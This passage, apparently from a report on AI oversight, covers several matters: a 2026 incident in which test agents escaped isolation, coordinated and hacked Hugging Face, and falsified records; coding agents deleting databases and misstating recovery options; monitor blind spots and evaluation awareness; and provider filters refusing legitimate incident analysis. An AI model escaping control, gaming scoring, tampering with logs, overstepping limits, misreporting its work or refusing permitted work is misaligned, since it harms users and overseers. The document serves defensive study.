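- There has to be good reason to believe that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden fault. This is harder to justify for models that learned from much of the same text or from each other's outputs, which can pass on traits that no reader would notice.

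Parts of an AI system meet these conditions. The shop can build its website from the same source code on two separate machines and compare the files. A developer can do the same with the program that filters its training data. If an AI translates an old payment program into a new language, engineers can run both versions on a million past orders and look for differences. However, the new version will reproduce any errors in the old one.

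### A repair checklist

1. Before the AI starts, write a test that fails because of the fault. It should come from a person who knows what the result must do, or from real records, and the AI must not be able to edit it. For the returns program, the third customer's dates are enough.

2. Limit what the repair can touch. Exclude the monitor, its settings and the release rule, and send the change to an engineer if it fails the test two or three times.

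3. Make the change reversible, and try reversing it before release. Restoring old code does not restore addresses that the new code has overwritten, so keep a copy of the data too. After retraining, keep the old weights and prompts. If a supplier hosts the model, find out how long the old version will stay available.

4. Rerun the tests for past failures, because a repair can bring an old fault back. After retraining, include tasks that have nothing to do with the repair.

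5. Keep at least one monitor out of training, and do not use it to choose between versions. If its verdicts have already influenced either, treat its earlier miss rate as out of date and measure it again.

6. Release the repair to a small share of customers, and measure whether the original problem goes away. If the only evidence of success is that the AI reports fewer problems, have a person examine a random sample of its work.

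## Investigating and recovering from an AI incident with AI

A repair starts from a known fault, but after a serious incident people may not know what the AI did, whether it is still doing it, or which logs and backups they can trust. They often have only hours to respond. AI can read logs far faster than people can, so it is most useful when there is also good reason to doubt it. In the summer of 2026, two teams investigated the same incident with different AI models and had different problems.

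### The July 2026 incident and the response

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and each other, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

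OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the response.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI closed the hole it had found and resumed the tests |
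| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert on OpenAI's own network led its responders to the connection |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

People had a warning two weeks before the break-in and had linked it to the right agents, but nobody stopped the run. In early July, responders treated the crash as a security problem in one service. Rebuilding that service happened to erase the message board, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them.

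OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI used the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

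### An investigation by a model that had taken part

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to learn how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, three people working full time would need about 13 years to read them.

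The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report, so it matters who commissions such work. Sol was also one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that it ran about 5% of the agents involved, and that an unreleased OpenAI research model ran about 95%. The agents doing the analysis therefore ran on the same model as some of the agents they investigated, and on a model from the same developer as the rest.

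Sol searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. It picked out the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The result was well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only part of it.

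This kind of search mostly finds what investigators ask it to look for. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators came across examples in follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total.

Wijk and colleagues describe three limits of their method. One is that Sol made errors that nobody caught for some time, and the investigators expect others remain. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

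Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent, running on the same model, review the case, and this made the account less accurate. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where other attacking agents had given their approval. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

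A monitor at Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The monitor flagged 1% of actions when it read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, by contrast, monitoring worked better when the monitor read the reasoning. This may be because the reasoning helps when a model openly plans to cheat, but misleads when the model has convinced itself that its actions are acceptable. Investigators could give one analyst the full record and another only the actions, then review the cases where the two analysts disagree.

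The method also offered no protection if Sol deliberately deceived the investigators. Copies of Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made Sol think of such cooperation. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could check only part of its work and are not confident they would have noticed a lie.

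They nevertheless think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. According to Albergotti, Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The limits affect some findings much more than others, because the investigators could test only parts of Sol's work against known answers. For example, the transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the analysis agents helped estimate the times from clues such as clock readings. The investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. The investigators had no comparable test for whether Sol had described an agent's motives fairly.

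Another test showed that most of the evidence was missing. The message board was a separate record from the transcripts, so the investigators could use it to check how complete the transcripts were. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had Sol search the transcripts for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and Sol found the authors of three. OpenAI later found six, so Sol had missed half of those it could have found. A larger test by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, in which Sol traced 93 of another 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

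### Hugging Face's investigation with a model on its own machines

Hugging Face had to work faster because it was trying to remove an attacker from its systems. AI had already helped it notice the break-in by sorting security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done and when, which credentials it had touched, and which activity was only a decoy.

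The team first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. With its help, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

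This was a failure of availability, because the commercial models gave no account of the attack rather than a false one. The team could not wait, because the attacker might still have had access. A provider's status page could show normal service while the filter blocks the analysis that investigators need.

The refusals came from more than one provider, so a contract with a second commercial supplier might not have helped. The models presumably had different weights, but the providers had similar rules about attack code. The company solved this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. The model would also have worked during an outage at a provider.

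Using GLM 5.2 did not guarantee an accurate analysis. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for it, and a model from another developer can still miss a step or repeat the attacker's version of events. The evidence was also confusing. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed, writes on the website of the security training organization SANS about a log full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like real intrusion tools. The team could not tell which code was harmful, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This made the recovery depend less on the AI, because a machine rebuilt from a clean copy is clean even if the analysis of the old one was wrong.

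Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was attacking it, so its analyst, GLM 5.2, was unrelated to the attacker only by luck. If the attacker had also been running on GLM 5.2, the team would have been investigating it with another copy of the same model without knowing.

| | METR and Redwood Research | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How and why the agents acted as they did | What the attacker did, and what it had reached |
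| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files | More than 17,000 logged events |
| AI analyst | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.2 |
| Relation to the attacking agents | Same model as about 5% of them, same developer as the rest | Different developer |
| Who controlled access to the analyst | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Main weakness | The analyst might share the agents' viewpoint or deceive people on their behalf | No published measure of the analyst's accuracy |

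Filters also hindered the outside investigators at first, until OpenAI gave them access to Sol without its cybersecurity filters. Wijk and colleagues call this access crucial for their work. The investigators had OpenAI's cooperation and were working on its premises, but a company in an emergency cannot count on getting such an exception in time. Lee concludes that a model is a real fallback only if it has been tested.

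### When recovery needs the thing that has failed

A recovery plan has a circular dependency if one of its steps needs the thing that has failed. An example is storing the instructions for restarting a server on that server.

Facebook discovered several such dependencies on 4 October 2021. Facebook's Santosh Janardhan explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that a command during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres. A bug prevented a tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and so withdrew from the internet. Engineers would normally have fixed this remotely, but their remote access relied on the same network, and the loss of DNS disabled many of their internal tools. They had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed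 them down. The outage lasted about six hours. Janardhan credits earlier drills with helping the company bring its services back safely, though none had simulated the loss of the whole network.

An AI repairer can be unavailable for similar reasons. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made a large number of them unreachable and cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude. A company could therefore lose its website and the AI it would have asked for help at the same time, even if it had chosen the two suppliers separately. According to Cloudflare's report, most customers also could not log in to its control panel, because the login page needed one of the failed services. Customers who wanted to reroute their traffic could not easily do so.

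AI can also delay a recovery by giving wrong information about it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he had told it not to change anything. The agent then said that rolling back to an earlier version could not restore the data. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. Someone who believed the agent might have spent days re-entering data by hand. The opposite error could be even worse, because a person who wrongly believes that a backup exists may overwrite the last good copy. People should check the database itself or ask its host to find out what can be restored, and test the restore on a separate machine.

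Backups can be lost together with the data they protect. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database with a single command to its hosting provider. The command also deleted the backups, which the provider kept in the same storage volume. The provider later restored the data from separate copies of its own.

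A recovery can also be incomplete because the agents left something behind. On 19 July 2026, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that agents in the earlier activity had left in a shared service and used them to regain administrator access. Recovery therefore includes replacing every password and key that an agent could have seen, even if that agent is no longer running.

### OpenAI's lesson about independent controls

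OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the controls that prevent attacks, detect them and limit their damage must be robust and independent of one another. Before the incident, many of its research workloads used the same credential for one shared service. That service supplied software to the agents, but it also gave them a place to leave messages and, because of a flaw, access to the internet. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, so that a failure in one does not compromise the other. It also recommends further controls in case an AI attacks the controls themselves.

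Some of OpenAI's other measures are less independent. It is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environment, and expanding its use of monitors that read its models' reasoning. If these monitors run on OpenAI models too, they may share blind spots with the models they check. They are still useful alongside the network controls, which do not depend on any model's judgement.

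### Preparing for an incident

Most of this preparation has to happen before anything goes wrong. The shop could do it as follows.

1. Keep logs that the guarded system cannot alter. For each action, they should include the exact time, and the account and model behind it. The reports on the July incident differ on how far the agents affected the records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts they read, though all of them were small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different logs, but the shop should not have to settle such a question during an emergency. It should also keep a second record from another source, such as the payment provider, so that its engineers can check whether the first is complete.

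2. Make sure that people can stop the system without its help. Asking an agent to shut itself down works only if the agent complies. Engineers should be able to cancel its credentials and cut its network connection from an account it cannot reach, without also stopping the logs. Decide in advance who may do this and who may approve a restart. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody responds. A rule like this might have stopped the run on 27 June.

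3. Choose a fallback model and test it. Run it on machines that would still work if the shop's main systems or usual supplier were down. Give it a realistic attack log, and check whether it refuses, how long it takes and how much it gets right. Repeat the test after every update, because newer models can refuse work that older ones did, as two did in Hall and Thompson's audit pilot. A small shop may not want to buy the necessary hardware, but it could rent a machine or arrange help from a security company that has already run such a test.

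4. Practise recovering by hand. Twice a year, switch off the AI and have an engineer restore the previous version of the website and a copy of the database on a clean machine. For each step, write down the passwords, network connections, suppliers and people it needs. If the incident could also disable one of these, find an alternative. Keep the instructions on paper or on a device that does not need the shop's network, and record how long the recovery takes.

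5. Plant findings to test the analysis agents. Before the agents read a copy of the log, an engineer adds invented events similar to the ones they are looking for, and keeps a private list so that none ends up in the final account. Suppose the agents find 14 of 20 planted events and 35 real ones. If real events are as easy to find as planted ones, the agents find about 70% of them, so there are about 50 real events in total. With only 20 planted events, the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 77. It could be higher still if the real events are harder to spot.

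6. Have people read random samples. The samples should include entries that the AI marked as harmless, since those are where its misses would be. Even if an engineer reads 300 such entries and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows for almost 700 important ones in a log of 70,000. People should therefore also read everything around the most important moments, such as when the agent first gained access it should not have had.

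7. Use a second analyst from another model family, and do not show it the first one's conclusions. Suppose the first finds 40 suspicious events, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. If they work independently, the second has found 24/40, or 60%, of the events the first found, so it has probably found about 60% of all of them. That suggests a total of 30/0.6, or 50. Together they have found 46, which leaves about four. This estimate is too low if the two models tend to miss the same events, so a person should still read the random samples even when the two analysts largely agree.

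## Judging whether the dependence is acceptable

Even a company that prepares well for incidents still has some dependence between its AI and the AI that checks it. Someone has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable for a given use and be able to defend the decision. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

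The engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until a test, a measurement or an inspection can support each of them. The whole argument applies only to the stated use. If the shop shows that its agent can safely change the text on buttons, that does not support any claim about refunds.

Some AI developers now make similar arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests.

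### Where a safety case assumes independence

A safety case can depend on an unstated assumption that failures are independent. The shop made this assumption when it multiplied the agent's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate on planted faults, which made harmful releases look ten times rarer than they were.

Pieces of evidence can also depend on each other. Suppose the shop's engineers think there is a 10% chance that their monitor is unfit for use. A fit monitor always passes a test, and an unfit one passes it a fifth of the time. After one pass, the chance that the monitor is unfit falls to about 2.2%. A pass on a second, independent test lowers it to about 0.4%. But if the agent's model wrote the cases for both tests, they may have the same gaps. If so, the second pass adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays near 2.2%, about five times the figure in the safety case.

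The review of the argument can have the same weakness. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may well find errors, but it is weak evidence that Claude is safe, because a model with a hidden fault could also approve a faulty argument about itself.

Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from most of the misalignment it considers, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. The lower confidence is reasonable because a fault that affects everything a model does could also affect monitors built from that model. The shop can look for such links in its own safety case by asking, for each pair of supporting statements, which single fact would make both false.

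### Five claims about the safeguard

For the shop's monitor, the safety case needs five sub-claims: the monitor sees the agent's activity, it can recognise the failure, it does not share the failure's cause, it is available, and its verdict leads to action in time. Four of them can be written as rates:

P(stopped | failure) = s × a × r × t

Here s is the share of failures that the monitor sees, a is the share of those for which it gives a verdict, r is the share of those that it recognises as failures, and t is the share of recognised failures that someone or something stops in time. The claim about shared causes determines which value of r the shop may use. If s is 98%, a is 99%, r is 80% on planted faults and t is 90%, the monitor appears to stop 70% of failures. If r is only 50% on the agent's own failures, the monitor stops 44%.

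*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects evidence on how these claims hold up inside AI companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found that they did not cover all the company's internal agents. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Even a small unmonitored share can pose a serious risk if it includes the most dangerous work.

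It is hard to measure how well a monitor recognizes harmful actions because they are rare, so developers often have to invent examples. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Testers can therefore change the measured miss rate about a hundredfold without changing the monitor.

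Separate evidence is also needed that a response will come in time to prevent harm. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies have monitors read transcripts of what agents have done, and people then examine the flagged activity and choose a response. By then, the harm may already have occurred. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages in which its system summarises flags and people review them.

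### Apollo's claims and the evaluators who would test them

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they would covertly act against their developers, wants outsiders to check claims like these. Its November 2026 proposal, by monika_j and Hobbhahn, sets out six claims about detection that a developer should be able to support, since monitors, often built from its own models, are now the main oversight of its internal agents. The first three are:

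1. Coverage: the developer runs monitors wherever it uses AI internally.
2. Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an agent operates inside the company outside its overseers' control.
3. Trust: the developer can trust the monitors themselves.

The claim about trust is the hardest to support if the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, since one copy might not report another's deliberate misbehaviour. The proposal covers noticing and disclosing such behaviour but leaves out containment, such as isolated environments and blocked actions. A company that uses it as a template has to add claims about stopping harm.

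Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside the developer with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that these evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) adds claims about the guarded model for them to test, including that training gave it no incentive to subvert its developers and that people would detect subversive reasoning.

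Charnock and colleagues describe how the evaluators could test the monitoring. To test coverage, they could send agent activity through the live system and see whether a monitor reads it. To test accuracy, they could check the developer's reported catch rates and read a sample of flags. To test the response, they could count how many flags a filter discards before a person sees them and use incident logs to work out how long each review took.

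Outsiders can do little of this by testing a finished model through an API. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

Developers have started to give this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

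### Technical, managerial and financial independence

An evaluator's access says little about whether the evaluator is free to report bad news. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking that systems meet their requirements, distinguishes three forms of independence for the people who do the checking:

- Technical independence means that they did not develop the system, and that they form their own understanding of the problem, with their own tools where possible.
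- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget, so they cannot end an unwelcome check by cutting it.

A developer whose own team builds the model, the monitor and the test of the monitor has none of these forms of independence. The test will omit any kind of failure the team overlooked when building the monitor, so the monitor will get an excellent score. The team may also have a launch date to meet. Moving the test to another department that reports to the board would help with the first two forms, but the company would still control the funding.

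Outside evaluators can lack independence too. METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's model and free credits to investigate the July incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers could not have been sure of that in advance.

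The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out several of these arrangements. Under its conditions, AI companies would not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and would not lose funding over an unflattering report.

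An independent audit does not make the monitor independent of the agent it guards, in the sense that engineering standards use for components. A fully independent auditor could correctly report that a monitor built on the same model as the agent shares all the agent's blind spots.

### The developer's case for testing its own safeguards

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They have access to everything a tester needs, including material they cannot safely publish. Anthropic notes that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Each outsider who sees such material adds to the risk of a leak, and written findings can create legal trouble. Charnock and colleagues cite a court order that required the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

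Developers are also faster than outside reviewers. Their monitoring changes continually, so an outside report may describe a system that no longer exists. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR accepts that a full investigation of one serious incident could take weeks or months.

Knowledge of the system may be the best of these reasons. METR called one of the flaws it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure. But Anthropic's staff knew the infrastructure and had not known about the flaw. The example is therefore a stronger argument for giving outsiders more access than for doing without them.

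The developer can test its monitors daily and after every change. Outsiders can write some of the test cases and keep them secret, choose which records to sample, and publish what they find. The shop can do the same on a small scale by paying an engineer from another company for a few days each quarter.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

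Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, can provide robustness. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

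Neither article requires a safeguard to be independent of the model it guards. A person could use a same-model monitor to help meet the duty of oversight, and the wording allows a backup to run on the same model as the system it replaces. The Act comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The shop's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system.

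Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to hire a third party each year, starting in 2028, for "an independent audit of compliance". They must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but a developer could apparently comply while its monitors ran on the same model they were monitoring, as long as it followed its published framework and met the law's other duties.

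The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for model evaluations. A company that wants an independent safeguard therefore has to set that requirement itself.

### When a judgement expires

A safety case describes the system as it was when examined. AISI suggests retesting models after significant updates, new tools, fine-tuning for a specific field, or outside advances that change what users can get from a model. Each of these changes affects some claims about a safeguard more than others.

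| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | The monitor's miss rate, on failures of the new version |
| New version of the monitor's model | The miss rate on stored failures, false alarms and refusals |
| New supplier or host for either model | The list of what the two share, and what happens in an outage |
| New tools or wider access for the agent | Whether the monitor sees the new activity, and what a miss would now cost |
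| Training that rewards or penalises something the monitor reads | Recognition, with evidence that played no part in the training |
| New filter or fewer reviewers | The share of flags that reach a person in time |

The change in training is the easiest to miss, because the monitor stays the same and the number of alarms may fall. Google's misplaced penalty accidentally made a model mention fewer of its shortcuts. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar error at Anthropic, where rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on the model's private reasoning. Customers cannot see such errors, so the shop should ask its supplier to report them and treat every new model version as possibly affected.

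The safety case should also expire on a set date, because some changes may go unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of frontier developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Retesting every quarter is probably enough for the shop if the shop also tests after each known change.

### Why test results may not carry over to use

A model may behave differently if it recognises that people are testing it. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that some properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they write. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered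 that it might be under evaluation.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be under test in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not consider this. Based on those 40 runs, the rate in that condition could be as high as about 7%.

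A less pessimistic reading is possible, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. If it wonders equally often in real use, the test may also be a fair sample. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

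The same problem affects tests of monitors. If the agent writes fuller explanations when it suspects a test, the monitor has more to read than it will have in use, and its measured miss rate will be too low. This gives the shop another reason to prefer failures from real work to staged ones. The AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

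### The coding agent at low and high stakes

AISI notes that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and the stakes of its task. The shop should therefore judge the same agent and monitor separately for low-stakes and high-stakes changes. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes each month, of which 9,800 affect only text and layout and 200 affect refunds, customer data or permissions. One change in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor running the same model as the agent misses half of the bad ones.

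For text and layout, the shop should accept the dependence. About ten changes a month are bad, and the monitor misses about five of them. If each costs $200 to reverse and apologise for, the loss is about $1,000 a month. Even if the monitor missed all ten, the loss would be only $2,000, so the shop can decide without knowing how independent the monitor is. Engineers would need more than 1,600 hours a month to spend ten minutes reading each of the 9,800 changes.

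This holds only if low-stakes changes really are low-stakes. A fixed program should check that a change touches no prices, payment code or settings, and should hold any change that has no verdict. The program must get the verdict from the monitor, not from the agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. An engineer should also read a random sample of changes each month to check whether the rate of bad ones has risen.

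For refunds, customer data and permissions, the shop should not accept the monitor as the only barrier. Of the 200 changes made each month, about 2.4 a year are bad, and the monitor misses about 1.2 of those. If each missed change costs $500,000 in stolen money, compensation and lost customers, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. Suppose that tests written by an engineer and half an hour of human review per change catch 80% of what the monitor misses. At $100 an hour, the review costs $120,000 a year, and with the tests it prevents about $480,000 in losses.

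The shop would still need this review with a better monitor, because it could not show that the monitor was good enough. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1% would require about 300 real failures of this kind, which would take 125 years to collect at 2.4 a year. Failures in text and layout are more common but too different to use instead. The shop should keep the AI monitor as an additional check, since it may catch what a tired engineer overlooks, and rely on fixed limits, such as the daily cap on refunds, to limit the loss when every check misses the same mistake.

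Even small changes to the monitor, its tests or the release rule belong in the high-stakes group, because one bad change there can weaken the check on every later change. For an AI developer, that group also includes any code its agents use to train or monitor their successors.
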